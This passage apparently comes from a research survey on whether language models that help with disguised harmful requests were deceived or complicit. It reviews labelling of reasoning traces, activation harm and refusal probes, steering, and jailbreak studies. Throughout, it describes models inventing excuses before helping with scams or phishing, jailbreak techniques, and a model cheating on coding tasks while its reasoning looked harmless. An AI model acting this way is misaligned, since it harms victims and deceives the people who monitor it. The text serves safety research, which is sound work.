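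### What the trace leaves out

All of this assumes that a trace contains the considerations that mattered, but they are often missing or appear in an order that makes them hard to interpret.

*HarmThoughts* examines the five sentences before each model first began planning or supplying harmful content. In 70% of the traces that reached that point, those sentences contained no sign of caution and no excuse for helping. Many of the prompts were plainly harmful, so this can't generally be because the models were fooled.

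A model can also produce excuses after it has started helping. One of the printed traces responds to an undisguised request for a phone scam script. The model starts planning in its third sentence and supplies details of the scam in its fourth. It doesn't mention that the script is a fictional example and that the user may be a writer until sentences 32 and 33, so those remarks can't have persuaded it to begin.

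Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested how well a model's behavior can be predicted from its reasoning trace. They collected traces from five open-weight reasoning models responding to harmful prompts. People and programs, including seven computer science graduate students, GPT-4.1 and several text classifiers, then used the traces to predict whether each final answer would be safe or unsafe. The researchers compared these predictions with those of a linear probe, which used the model's activations at the end of a sentence of reasoning rather than the text.

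In the comparison with people on 60 test cases, the probe had the highest F1 score after training on just 100 examples. Students who had studied those same examples did worse than students who hadn't. Interviews afterwards showed that they had relied on superficial cues, such as the length of a trace and its transition words.

The larger tests gave similar results. For s1.1-7B on StrongReject, the probe scored 69.1%, against 52.1% for GPT-4.1-nano and 51.8% for a classifier built to recognise harmful text. Guessing in proportion to the share of safe answers would have scored 27.0%. The text classifiers tended to predict a harmful answer when the reasoning sounded harmful, but the answer was often safe. Some models wrote that a task was illegal and then explained how to do it, while others wrote alarming traces and refused.

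The activation probe did not outperform text classifiers on every model. On a measure of how well each method ranks cases from most to least likely to end safely, a text classifier roughly matched the probe for R1-Qwen-7B (53.2% against 52.7%) and beat it for R1-Llama-8B (61.1% against 54.2%).

The probe could also predict the outcome before the reasoning was finished. Its F1 score rose steadily from about 50% with none of the trace to 75–80% with all of it. Probes trained only on complete traces predicted the outcome from partial ones better than probes trained for that task. Chan and colleagues suggest that a model may largely settle on its answer early and spend the later sentences elaborating. If so, some excuses are more a comment on the model's decision than a cause of it. But Yong and Bach found that the harm reading falls after an excuse, which suggests that other excuses do have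 an effect.

The probe predicts whether the answer will be unsafe, not whether the model has recognised the harm. Deceived and complicit runs both end in unsafe answers, so this probe can't tell them apart. Chan and colleagues also note that the relationship they found may be only a correlation. Their results do show that activations can hold information about what a model will do that careful readers of the trace miss.

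*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026) found something similar in models that cheated on programming tasks. Their reasoning could look harmless while their activations showed signs of the cheating.

A reasoning trace can support a finding of complicity much better than a finding of deception. If a model writes that a request is dangerous and then helps, the danger at least appeared in the text it was producing. When the trace doesn't mention danger, the model may have missed it or registered it without writing it down.

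### Rules for labelling

The following rules adapt sentence-by-sentence labelling to disguised requests.

1. Give the labellers the request and the whole trace. Hide the activation readings and the final answer, and mix in traces from the matched benign requests without indicating which are which.
2. Mark a sentence as *stating harm* only if it names a harm, a victim or a rule that the request would break, or admits that the model should refuse. "Let me be careful here" isn't enough.
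3. For each excuse, record whether the user supplied it or the model added it. Repeating the user's cover story doesn't count as an excuse.
4. Record where the model first states the harm, first offers an excuse and first starts on the task.
5. Class the trace as *harm stated*, *excuse only* or *silent*. Only "harm stated" supports a finding of complicity by itself. The other two classes leave the question open.
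6. Have at least two people label a sample independently, and report how often they agree. If a program labels the rest, report its errors on that sample.

Rule 5 counts a trace as "harm stated" even if the model then accepts the user's explanation. It is worth recording separately whether a careful person would also have accepted it, because a model that weighs a real risk against a convincing explanation has behaved better than one that invents its own.

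### A worked trace

Suppose that a user asks for a message that looks as if a bank had sent it, and says that it is for a staff training course. The request contains one cue that the story is false: the message should ask for real card details, and the replies should go to the user's private address. The model helps, after writing this invented trace:

| | Sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The user wants a message that looks as if it came from a bank." | Neutral |
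| 2 | "It's for a staff training course." | Neutral, because the user supplied this story |
| 3 | "But a course wouldn't need anyone's real card details." | Notices the cue |
| 4 | "Collecting those would be fraud." | States harm |
| 5 | "Maybe the trainer just wants the exercise to feel realistic." | Excuse that the model added |
| 6 | "I'll start with the layout of the message." | Starts on the task |
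| 7 | "I should add a note that it's for training only." | Warning while helping |

This trace belongs in the class "harm stated". The model names the crime in sentence 4, before it begins the task, then justifies helping with a motive that the user never mentioned. The user said the message was for training, but that doesn't explain the card details, and sentence 3 shows that the model had noticed this.

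The researcher should still look at the traces from the matched benign request, in which the message asks for no real details and the replies go to the company's training office. If the model writes "Collecting those would be fraud" there too, it writes the sentence out of habit, and the sentence is only weak evidence that it recognized the disguised request as harmful.

Without sentence 4, the trace becomes "excuse only", though it is still fairly incriminating because sentence 3 contains an objection and sentence 5 answers it. A labeller might reasonably want to call this complicity, but the trace doesn't explain what would be wrong with collecting the details. The objection could reflect puzzlement at an odd feature of the exercise rather than suspicion of a crime.

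If we also remove sentences 3 and 5, the model only repeats the cover story, plans the layout and adds a note about training. The note could equally be a warning or an ordinary label for course material. A model that believed the cover story would write this trace, but one that noticed the fraud and didn't mention it might write it too.

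## Measuring recognition of harm in the activations

When a reasoning trace never mentions danger, the model's activations may still show whether it recognized any. Researchers measure this by comparing the activations for a request with those for groups of harmful and harmless examples, but it is hard to make sure that the groups differ in harmfulness and not in something that usually accompanies it. Matched benign requests help control for vocabulary and style. Refusal is harder to control for, because safety-trained models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones. A classifier that separates the two groups may only be detecting that the model is about to refuse. It would then give a low harm reading to any disguised request the model helps with, so a model that recognized the harm and helped anyway would look deceived.

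### Two places to take a reading

Zhao and colleagues dealt with this by reading the activations at two points. Before a chat model receives the user's text, software wraps it in a template that adds markers showing where the user's turn ends and the model's reply should begin. The researchers took one reading at the last token of the user's text and another at the last token of the template, just before the model starts to write. Either reading can reflect the whole request.

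Models refused less often without the closing markers, which led the researchers to suspect that the markers mattered. In small versions of three models (7 or 8 billion parameters), removing the markers from openly harmful requests lowered the refusal rate from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2. The models still refused most requests, so refusal can't depend on the markers alone.

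To find out what each position encodes, the researchers first averaged the activations separately for harmful requests that a model refused and harmless requests that it accepted, which gave two centres at each position. They then looked at the model's mistakes, because in these cases the harmfulness of the request didn't match the model's response. The mistakes were harmful requests that it had accepted and harmless requests that it had refused, such as a question about "strangling" options, which is a trading strategy.

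| Mistake | Nearer centre at the end of the user's text | Nearer centre at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, accepted | Harmful and refused | Harmless and accepted |
| Harmless request, refused | Harmless and accepted | Harmful and refused |

At the end of the user's text, the mistakes grouped by whether the request was harmful, while at the end of the template they grouped by whether the model refused. These results are averages over many requests, and in Llama 2 the grouping by refusal appeared only in the later layers. The researchers also tested the neighbouring tokens, but both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in all three models only at the last token of the user's text.

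The researchers built the centres at both positions mostly from the same kinds of example, in which harm and refusal go together. This doesn't guarantee that one position will measure harm and the other refusal. Only the mistakes, in which harm and refusal don't go together, can show whether the positions measure different things.

### Calculating the two scores

The scores use *cosine similarity*, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite:

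cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

For each layer *l*, let *h* be the activations at the last token of the user's text, and let *μ* be the centre of a group at the same position. The *harm score* is the average, over all *L* layers, of how much closer the request is to the harmful centre than to the harmless one:

Δ_harm = (1/*L*) Σ_*l* [cos(*h_l*, *μ_l*(harmful)) − cos(*h_l*, *μ_l*(harmless))]

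The *refusal score* has the same form, but uses the activations *g* at the last token of the template and centres for refused and accepted requests:

Δ_refuse = (1/*L*) Σ_*l* [cos(*g_l*, *μ_l*(refused)) − cos(*g_l*, *μ_l*(accepted))]

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and at one layer the harmful centre was (4, 3) and the harmless centre was (4, −3). A new request has activations (3, 4). All three vectors have length 5. The request's similarity to the harmful centre is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25 = 0.96, and to the harmless centre it is (3 × 4 − 4 × 3) / 25 = 0. The score at this layer is 0.96 − 0 = 0.96, so the request looks harmful.

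Suppose the model has one other layer, with the same centres, where the request's activations are (12, −5). Their length is 13, so the similarities are 33/65 ≈ 0.51 and 63/65 ≈ 0.97, and the score is about −0.46. The request's overall harm score is the average of 0.96 and −0.46, or 0.25. This is positive even though the request falls on the harmless side in one of the two layers, so it is useful to keep each layer's score along with the average.

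Zhao and colleagues treat a score above zero as harmful, meaning the request is nearer to the harmful centre. They acknowledge that a different cut-off may work better, because the groups probably overlap.

### Showing that harm and refusal have different directions

The harm direction is the difference between the harmful and harmless centres at the end of the user's text, and the refusal direction is the corresponding difference at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, so they were nearly at right angles. By comparison, new requests that the model refused had an average similarity of 0.57 to the refusal direction.

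A low similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the choice of test questions can produce it. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026), an independent researcher working with small open-weight models, also found a similarity of about 0.1 and at first concluded that refusal relied on a feature separate from harm. Kwon withdrew the claim after finding that the test questions included many harmless ones that the model had refused because of their alarming words, and that these had pushed the two directions apart.

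Steering gives better evidence, but measuring refusals alone isn't enough. Zhao and colleagues found that adding either direction to a model's activations could make it refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3, the harm direction produced refusals 94% of the time at the best layer and the refusal direction 100%. The harm direction was much less effective on the other two models. It may have made the requests seem harmful to the model, or it may have triggered refusal directly. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because both end in a refusal.

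The researchers therefore designed a *reply inversion task*, in which recognizing harm and refusing lead to different answers. They give the model a request, ask whether it could cause harm, and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, the correct answer is "No", which is also how refusals often begin. Steering should change the answer to "Certainly" if it makes the request seem harmful, but leave it as "No" if it only encourages refusal.

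| Request | Steering | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Towards harm | Changes from "No" to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Towards refusal | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmless | Away from refusal | Tends to change to "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Away from harm | Changes from "Certainly" to "No" |
| Harmful | Away from refusal | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

Steering along the two directions had opposite effects, which suggests that they are not imperfect measurements of the same thing. In the third row, moving a harmless request away from the refusal direction made the model more likely to say that the request could cause harm. If that direction represented harm, the request should have looked even safer. The result makes sense if the direction controls whether the model uses agreeable or declining words, largely regardless of what the words mean in context.

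Some of the difference between the effects of the harm and refusal directions could come from where the researchers applied them. They applied the harm direction only to the tokens before the question, but the refusal direction to the whole input, because it had almost no effect when applied to the earlier tokens alone. In another test they steered at the same position each time, and the direction from the last token of the user's text changed the answers more than directions from neighbouring tokens. They also had to word the question differently for different models, since small models sometimes responded to the request instead of the question. The task shows only that the refusal direction promotes a certain kind of word, which may be less than a decision to refuse, because answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to help.

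### What disguises do to the scores

Zhao and colleagues then calculated both scores for three kinds of manipulated prompt. The first adds a string of apparently meaningless characters that an algorithm optimised, the second puts the request inside a role-play template, and the third rewords the request persuasively. Persuasive rewording is closest to a disguised request in the ordinary sense.

Some persuasive prompts had negative harm scores. The other two kinds of prompt generally pushed the refusal score below zero, but the harm score sometimes stayed high. When a model helps, a low harm score suggests it was deceived, while a high harm score with a low refusal score suggests it was complicit.

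A detector that uses the harm score still flagged between 41.6% and 75% of the persuasive prompts that had worked, depending on the model. Persuasion evidently deceived the models on some requests and not on others, so a researcher can't tell which failure occurred from the kind of disguise and has to measure each request separately.

A model can help with a harmful request that has a high harm score even when the request isn't disguised. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The model began to accept other harmful requests, but their harm scores hardly changed. The training had changed how the model responded to harmful requests while leaving its representation of harm almost intact.

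A low harm score is harder to interpret. Even after the checks on the test case rule out a missing cue or missing knowledge, the score could be low because it doesn't work on requests of that kind.

### The dispute over earlier results

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) concluded in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, which first circulated in 2024, that manipulated prompts usually succeed by making the request seem less harmful. They tested 26 kinds of jailbreak on seven open-weight models. To find a harm direction, they compared harmful questions with harmless versions, written by ChatGPT, that kept most of the words and sentence structure. At the end of the instruction, successful jailbreaks had lowered the harm reading in most of the models.

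The size of the drop poorly predicted whether a jailbreak worked. Prompts that hid the question among unrelated writing tasks tended to lower the reading most, but they weren't the most successful. One role-play prompt lowered it much less in Qwen 14B but succeeded about 96% of the time.

Ball and colleagues also tested whether the drop mattered. They calculated the average change that each kind of jailbreak made to the activations, then subtracted that change from runs in which other kinds had succeeded. On Vicuna 13B this cut the success rate from 100% to about 2%, while subtracting a random vector cut it only to 66%. When they removed the part of the change along the harm direction before subtracting the rest, the success rate fell only to 48%. So the harm direction, whatever it measures, contributed a great deal to the jailbreaks' success on this model. On MPT 7B, removing that part first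 made hardly any difference.

In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion with probes. They trained three kinds of probe to distinguish harmful requests from harmless rewrites, using the last token of each prompt, and applied them to prompts from seven jailbreak methods on five models. In the early layers, the probes classified most of the jailbreak prompts as safe. They classified some of these as safe in every layer, and others as harmful by the last layers. The early-layer results deserve less weight, because on Llama 2 the probes only approached 99% accuracy from about the tenth layer.

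Zhao and colleagues object that earlier studies, including the one by Ball and colleagues, measured activations at the last token, where they mostly reflect refusal. A manipulated prompt may resemble harmless prompts there only because the model is about to accept both. Zhao and colleagues don't discuss *JailbreakLens*, but the same objection applies because its probes also use activations at the last token.

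Details in both studies support the objection. Ball and colleagues checked their harm direction by adding it to harmless questions, which the models then refused, but adding a refusal direction would have the same effect. He and colleagues looked at which words each probe's direction promoted. For two of the three probes, the safe end promoted words such as "Sure" and "certain", and the harmful end promoted "cannot" and sometimes "Sorry". Models use these words to begin accepting or refusing a request, and none of them is about harm, but He and colleagues took them as confirmation that the probes had found a concept of safety.

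Ball and colleagues partly addressed this objection. They knew that the end of the instruction is closely related to refusal, so they built a second harm direction by averaging over every token of the prompt. The drop was still there, though smaller in most models, which is some evidence that perceived harm really fell. The evidence is limited because a better direction doesn't remove the influence of refusal if the readings still come from the end of the instruction.

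Kwon's results also suggest that a suitable probe can extract information about harm from the last position. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 59% of a set of harmless questions with alarming words, but a harm probe at the last token of the prompt gave the questions an average score of only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the probe had mainly been detecting refusal, the average should have been much higher.

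The researchers disagree less than their headline claims suggest. Ball and colleagues allow that a model might recognise harm and still fail to refuse, He and colleagues found manipulated prompts that looked harmful in the late layers, and Zhao and colleagues found persuasive prompts that looked harmless. They disagree about how often a disguise keeps the model from recognising harm, and a drop in measured harmfulness at the last position alone can't settle that question.

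| Measurement, when the model helps | What a low value supports | What a high value supports |
|---|---|---|
| Harm score at the end of the user's text | The model didn't register the harm, provided the score works on such requests | The model registered the harm |
| Refusal score at the end of the template | The disguise weakened refusal, for whatever reason | Something in the request prompted refusal, but the model helped anyway |
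| Harm probe or direction at the end of the template | Very little, because the low value may only reflect the coming help | The model probably registered the harm |

A high value from a harm probe at the last position is more informative than a low one. Because the model went on to help, the high value is unlikely to reflect an upcoming refusal. The matched benign request should still score lower, since otherwise the wording alone could explain the high value.

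### Checking the reading on unfamiliar requests

A probe can work almost perfectly on the kind of request it was trained on and fail on others. Kwon trained a harm probe on AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and on ordinary harmless instructions. The probe gave AdvBench requests an average score of 0.97, but it gave the unsafe questions in XSTest, which are phrased differently, an average of 0.49. With a cut-off of 0.5, a question with that average score would count as harmless.

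Disguised requests nearly always have unfamiliar phrasing, so a probe like this could make a complicit model look deceived. When Kwon added harmful examples from another source, the probe detected more of the unsafe questions, but its false alarms on XSTest's safe questions rose from 12% to 64%. False alarms like these could make a deceived model look complicit.

The original probe still ranked questions by harmfulness fairly well. When one safe and one unsafe question were picked at random from XSTest, it scored the unsafe one higher 79% of the time. Comparing a disguised request with its benign versions may therefore work when a fixed cut-off doesn't. If the disguised request scores 0.40 and its benign versions all score below 0.10, the cut-off classifies it as harmless, but the comparison suggests that the model detected some sign of harm.

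AdvBench requests averaged 0.983 with alarming words and 0.982 without them, so such words alone don't explain the failure. The probe seems to have learned something about harm, but in a form tied to AdvBench's phrasing.

Kwon, who works alone, did most of these tests on one very small model, so the exact numbers may not carry over to larger ones. But the detector that Zhao and colleagues built from their harm score had the same basic problem. It did poorly on an unfamiliar set of harmful posts with two of their three models, and improved greatly once they added a few dozen examples of the same kinds of harm.

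One reason may be that models represent different kinds of harm differently. In Qwen2, the harm direction for requests involving hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of only 0.6 to the harm directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for refusal directions. In the reply inversion task, steering away from harm with this category's own direction could make the model answer "No" to every harmful request in the category. The rate was 32% with the direction for political campaigning and 52% with an average of all the categories' directions. It was also 100% with the direction for adult content, so some categories share a representation. Someone studying disguised weapon requests should therefore include examples about weapons when building the centres, rather than rely on a general collection of harmful requests.

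### Readings that the manipulation can't affect

Some manipulations leave the prompt unchanged and force the reply to begin with words of agreement. Each token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so a harm reading taken at the end of the prompt will be identical with and without the manipulation.

Kwon found that this manipulation cut refusals from 100% to 3% on the small Qwen model. The harm reading averaged 0.975 on the requests that the model now helped with, which shows that the model registered the harm before it started to reply. Kwon points out that the manipulation could not have lowered this reading, so the fact that it stayed high adds no further evidence.

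Kwon learned more by weakening the manipulation until the model refused 41 requests and helped with 29. In this small sample, the harm reading was now modestly related to the outcome. When one refused and one accepted request were picked at random, the refused one had the higher reading 63–72% of the time, depending on the layer.

A model computes its activations on the prompt before it generates any of the reply. If a researcher runs the same disguised request ten times, the reading at the end of the prompt will therefore be the same each time, apart from tiny numerical differences, even if the model refuses in some runs and helps in others. The ten runs provide only one independent reading of the prompt, and any difference between the runs must arise after the reply begins.

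For a reasoning model, that means taking readings during the trace as well, as Yong and Bach did after each sentence.

Readings taken after the prompt can also mislead, because they depend on the words the model has just produced. Kwon measured the activations along the harm direction at the start of the reply. The value was 2.80 when the model answered normally, 0.22 when the manipulation forced it to begin by agreeing, and −0.82 when Kwon forced it to begin with an unrelated, harmless phrase. So the low readings may largely have reflected the innocuous opening words rather than a loss of the model's recognition of harm.

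The same thing could happen in a reasoning trace. After a sentence such as "I'll start with the layout of the message", the harm reading may fall because the sentence is about layout. The researcher should compare this reading with the one after a similar sentence in the trace for the matched benign request. Yong and Bach's method of regenerating a sentence without its excuse can also control for this, because it keeps the earlier trace the same.

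### Probes that predict whether a disguise will work

Probes can also be trained on disguised requests themselves. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts that used 35 methods. They trained probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether each attempt would succeed. On new attempts that used methods from the training data, the probes were over 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for two others, compared with 50% for guessing.

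The probes did much worse on unfamiliar methods. Kirch and colleagues took the ten most successful methods and left each one out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the missing method was typically below 70%, and in many cases the probe did worse than guessing, though probes for a Mistral model transferred better. The researchers conclude that different methods rely on different features of the prompt.

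This is compatible with Ball and colleagues' finding that subtracting the effect of one kind of jailbreak can undo another. If the subtracted vectors mainly push the model back towards refusal, they could stop many jailbreaks that work in different ways. So the finding doesn't show that the jailbreaks all affected the model's recognition of harm in the same way.

Even an accurate probe of this sort couldn't distinguish deceived from complicit compliance, and neither could the probe that Chan and colleagues used to predict unsafe answers. The study by Kirch and colleagues is more useful for deciding how to test a harm probe. A probe that works on familiar disguises may fail on a new kind, so researchers should leave at least one whole family of disguises out of its training data and report the results on that family separately.

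### Taking readings for one disguised request

Consider again the weapon disguised as a maths exercise. The researcher builds the centres from harmful and harmless requests that include weapons and maths, chooses the layers and any cut-off using those requests, and confirms that the harm score sorts the model's mistakes by harmfulness. Only then does the researcher score the test case. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

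| Request | Harm score | Refusal score | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.30 | 0.25 | Refuses |
| Maths exercise about a weapon | 0.21 | −0.12 | Helps |
| Five benign maths exercises | −0.08 to 0.03 | −0.20 to −0.10 | Helps |

The disguise has lowered the refusal score to the level of the benign exercises, but the harm score is still well above theirs. This is evidence that the model was complicit rather than deceived. If the trace doesn't mention the weapon's purpose, the harm score may be the only sign that the model recognized it.

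If the harm score for the disguised exercise were −0.02 instead, it would fall within the range of the benign ones. The model might have been deceived, but any request laid out as a maths exercise might also get a low score. To check, the researcher can write a version that keeps the layout but states openly that the object is for injuring someone. If that version scores high, the measurement can detect harm in a maths exercise, and −0.02 is reasonable evidence that the model missed the disguised harm. If it scores low even though the model calls it harmful when asked, the measurement doesn't work on maths exercises, and the −0.02 score can't support a finding of deception.

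## Testing whether recognised harm affects the answer

A high harm reading shows that a model's activations contain information about harm, but the rest of the computation may not use it. Similarly, a sentence in a reasoning trace such as "maybe the user is a novelist" may have led the model to help, or the model might have helped without it. To find out, researchers have to change something during a run and see whether the answer changes. They can replace the excuse, push the harm reading back up, or tell the model to consider safety before it answers.

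### Replacing the excuse

Yong and Bach ran the replacement test on s1.1-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Whenever GPT-5 classed a sentence in the trace as an excuse, they paused the model and had it rewrite the sentence until GPT-5 no longer classed it as one. The earlier reasoning stayed the same, so any difference right after the sentence had to come from the sentence.

They measured the harm reading before and after each version, along with a *compliance score*. This score uses a direction that separates responses in which the model helped from responses in which it refused. Across 102 hand-annotated cases, the average changes were:

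| Sentence | Change in compliance score | Change in harm reading |
|---|---|---|
| Original excuse | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
| Replacement without an excuse | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

All six types of excuse lowered the harm reading and raised the compliance score. Assuming that the user meant well lowered the harm reading most, by 4.1, and speculating about legal exceptions lowered it least, by 1.9. Treating the request as hypothetical raised the compliance score most, by 4.4.

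Changes in the harm reading are more trustworthy than its absolute level. Yong and Bach describe a negative reading in one place as a sign that the model recognised the harm, and in another as a sign that it saw less harm. The starting level also depends on how they built the direction. Openly harmful requests scored below zero when they built it from activations in the model's responses, and well above zero when they built it from activations in the prompts. In the trace they analysed with both versions, both readings dropped at the excuses.

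The compliance score in the table describes the model's activations after one sentence, not how often the model helps. The model could have written a new excuse two sentences later. To test the effect on the answer, a researcher should let the model finish many times from each version. If it helps in 45 of 50 runs that continue from the excuse and in 20 of 50 that continue from a replacement, the excuse made a large difference. If it helps in 44 of the 50 replacement runs, that particular excuse hardly mattered, although the researcher should check whether the model invented another one.

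In a different experiment, Yong and Bach added excuses written by s1.1-7B to harmful requests and gave these to other models, including the safety-trained model that s1.1-7B was built from. The excuses got past those models' safety training. This shows that such excuses can change a model's answer, although here they were part of the user's request, so they worked as a cover story and not as the model's own reasoning.

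### Why the time of measurement matters

A complicit model can look deceived if its excuse lowers the harm reading. Suppose the harm reading is 3.0 when a model first describes the weapon in the maths exercise, and 0.3 after it decides the user is a novelist. The matched exercise about a trowel gives readings between 0.1 and 0.5 throughout. A researcher who measures only at the start of the answer would see 0.3 and conclude that the model never noticed the weapon.

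The researcher should use the highest reading before the model starts on the task, rather than the last one. A longer trace is more likely to contain a high reading by chance, so the researcher should compare this value with the highest reading in benign traces of similar length.

The reading could also fall because the excuse is worded harmlessly, as happened with Kwon's forced opening words. If the reading recovers a few sentences later, the wording probably caused the drop. If it stays low while the model works on the weapon, the excuse more likely changed how the model represents the request.

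### Whether the decision came first

Some of Yong and Bach's own measurements suggest that s1.1-7B was inclined to help before it wrote any excuses. At the last token of the prompt, its compliance score for harmful requests was strongly positive, while the score of the model it was built from was strongly negative. Reasoning training had apparently made the model more compliant in general, though an excuse could still have changed the outcome of a particular run.

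*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) goes further, arguing that reasoning about safety is largely *post-hoc rationalisation*, meaning that it justifies a decision the model has already reached. The study cut traces short at different points and sampled eight final responses from each. With only the first 20% of a trace, the responses already varied little in whether they refused or helped, and later reasoning rarely changed the outcome. In all four models, most segments of the traces had little effect on the decision. The paper also notes that an early decision isn't always a fault, since some requests are clear enough to need no deliberation.

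Outside safety research, there is good evidence that models can reason backwards from an answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls an answer *pre-committed* if it is settled before the reasoning starts. When researchers steer a model towards a wrong answer, its reasoning may support that answer with false premises, or start from true premises and draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes Claude 3.5 Haiku facing a calculation it couldn't do directly, for which the user had suggested an answer. The model worked backwards from the suggestion to find an intermediate step that would lead to it. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the reasoning changed to match.

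*HarmThoughts* defines intent rationalization as reasoning that starts from the conclusion that the model will comply and works backwards. A labeller can't tell from the words alone whether the decision came first, because a sentence that led the model to comply could be identical to one written after it had decided.

### How much the trace settles

If models always decided before they reasoned, the same prompt should give the same outcome whatever reasoning the model wrote. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested this on four open-weight models with 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and some borderline. For each prompt, they generated five reasoning traces and sampled five final responses from each trace. An automated judge scored each response from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

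They then compared the standard deviation of scores across all responses to a prompt with the standard deviation across responses from a single trace. Suppose a prompt has two traces, and every response from one scores 0 while every response from the other scores 1. The standard deviation is 0.5 for the prompt but 0 within each trace, so the score depends entirely on which trace the model wrote.

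In all four models, fixing the trace substantially reduced the variation. For gpt-oss-20b, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003, so the trace almost entirely determined whether it refused. Many prompts showed no variation even without a fixed trace, because the model refused every time. Those prompts can't show when the model decided, since it might have decided at once or deliberated and reached the same conclusion in every run.

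The prompts with mixed outcomes are more informative. Their outcomes hardly vary once the trace is held fixed, so the variation came from differences between traces.

An argument in the trace may not be what made the difference. Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 prompts with mixed outcomes and had the models continue from longer and longer pieces of each trace. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, the outcome was often settled after the first sentence. For one request about identity theft, the average compliance score over 15 responses was 0.98 when the opening presented the question as something the model was trying to work out, and 0.00 when it presented the question as somebody else's. Neither opening contained an excuse. The framing didn't always have the same effect, though, since another opening of the first kind scored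 only 0.18.

The same openings had broadly similar effects on another model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, so both may have picked up the association from their teacher. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome settled more gradually over the trace. That model was explicitly trained to reason about safety rules, but it is also larger, so the study doesn't show which difference was responsible.

These findings fit the claims of *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* better than they may seem to. If a decision depends on the opening sentence of the trace, it is made after the trace begins but settled by the time 20% of the trace is complete. An excuse in the tenth sentence of such a trace probably had little influence on the answer.

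Yamaguchi and colleagues also give an example in which weakening refusal seems to have produced the excuse. Normally, gpt-oss-20b recognised that a request for help with an illegal drug laboratory was forbidden, and refused. When the researchers suppressed its refusal signal, it reasoned that the user might be a scientist or an entrepreneur, still noted that some of the wording hinted at something clandestine, and then helped. This is only one example, and the intervention typically cut the models' scores on ordinary reasoning tests by 5–30%, so it disturbed more than refusal. But the excuse appeared only after the researchers had weakened refusal.

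There is no single answer to whether excuses cause compliance or follow it. Excuses shift a model's internal state towards helping, but some models were inclined to help before they wrote any. Yong and Bach's safety-trained version of s1.1-7B, which had a lower compliance score, often wrote excuses and refused anyway. An excuse seems to matter most in a model that is already close to helping. The order matters little for telling deceived from complicit compliance, because a model that recognised the danger and helped was complicit even if its excuse had no effect. It matters more for preventing the failure by removing excuses from the reasoning.

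### Restoring the harm reading

Restoring a model's recognition of harm is a more direct way to test whether that recognition affects its answer. Yong and Bach let s1.1-7B write an excuse for helping, then steered its activations towards perceived harm, at every layer, while it generated the rest. Without steering, about 90% of its answers accurately outlined how to carry out the harmful request. The model refused more often as they increased the steering strength.

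In a printed example, they adjusted the steering strength at each layer to counteract that layer's harm reading, then scaled it down to a tenth so that the text stayed fluent. The model had just supposed that a request to promote violent extremism might be for a story. After steering, it reasoned that the user might be planning something illegal, and it refused.

If restoring the model's harm representation makes it refuse again, that representation can still influence its decision, and the earlier drop may help explain why it complied. If the representation recovers but the model still helps, recognising the harm alone isn't enough to make it refuse.

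As in the steering experiments of Zhao and colleagues, a model might start refusing again only because the steering triggered refusal directly. Yong and Bach tried to rule this out with a classification task similar in purpose to the reply inversion task. They gave reasoning models harmful requests and asked whether each could cause harm. The models said the requests were safe when steered away from harm, but declined to answer when steered away from compliance. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. So the harm direction seems to affect the model's judgement of the request and not just its willingness to reply.

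Researchers who repeat the test should add two controls. The first is to push the activations by the same amount in a random direction, because any large enough disturbance might disrupt a harmful answer. The second is to apply the harm steering to the matched benign request. If a model also refuses to help design a garden trowel under that steering, its refusal of the weapon exercise is very weak evidence that it recognised the harm.

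The steering results come from one 7-billion-parameter model responding to openly harmful requests. Larger models may respond differently, and the test may work less well on a deceived model. A deceived model's activations never represented the request as dangerous, so steering would add a recognition of harm that was never there. The model might then refuse, but that would show only that recognising the harm would have helped it refuse.

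### Restoring the refusal signal

Some models recognise harm but still help because their refusal no longer works properly. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) compared versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B that researchers had deliberately made compliant by changing their weights, the stored numbers that determine how a model computes. Some were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, some were trained to imitate harmful answers, and some had their refusal signal weakened directly. All of them gave very harmful answers to openly harmful requests.

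The researchers then tried to restore the original model's refusal signal. Let *v* be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and let *a* be the value of the activations along it. They changed the activations *h* of the altered model as follows:

*h*(new) = *h* + λ(*a*(original) − *a*(altered))*v*

If a request has a value of 5 along the refusal direction in the original model and 1 in the altered model, setting λ to 1 adds 4 along that direction and changes nothing else. A λ above 1 overshoots the original value. Kabir and Tiganj tried different strengths and layers, and used random directions as a control.

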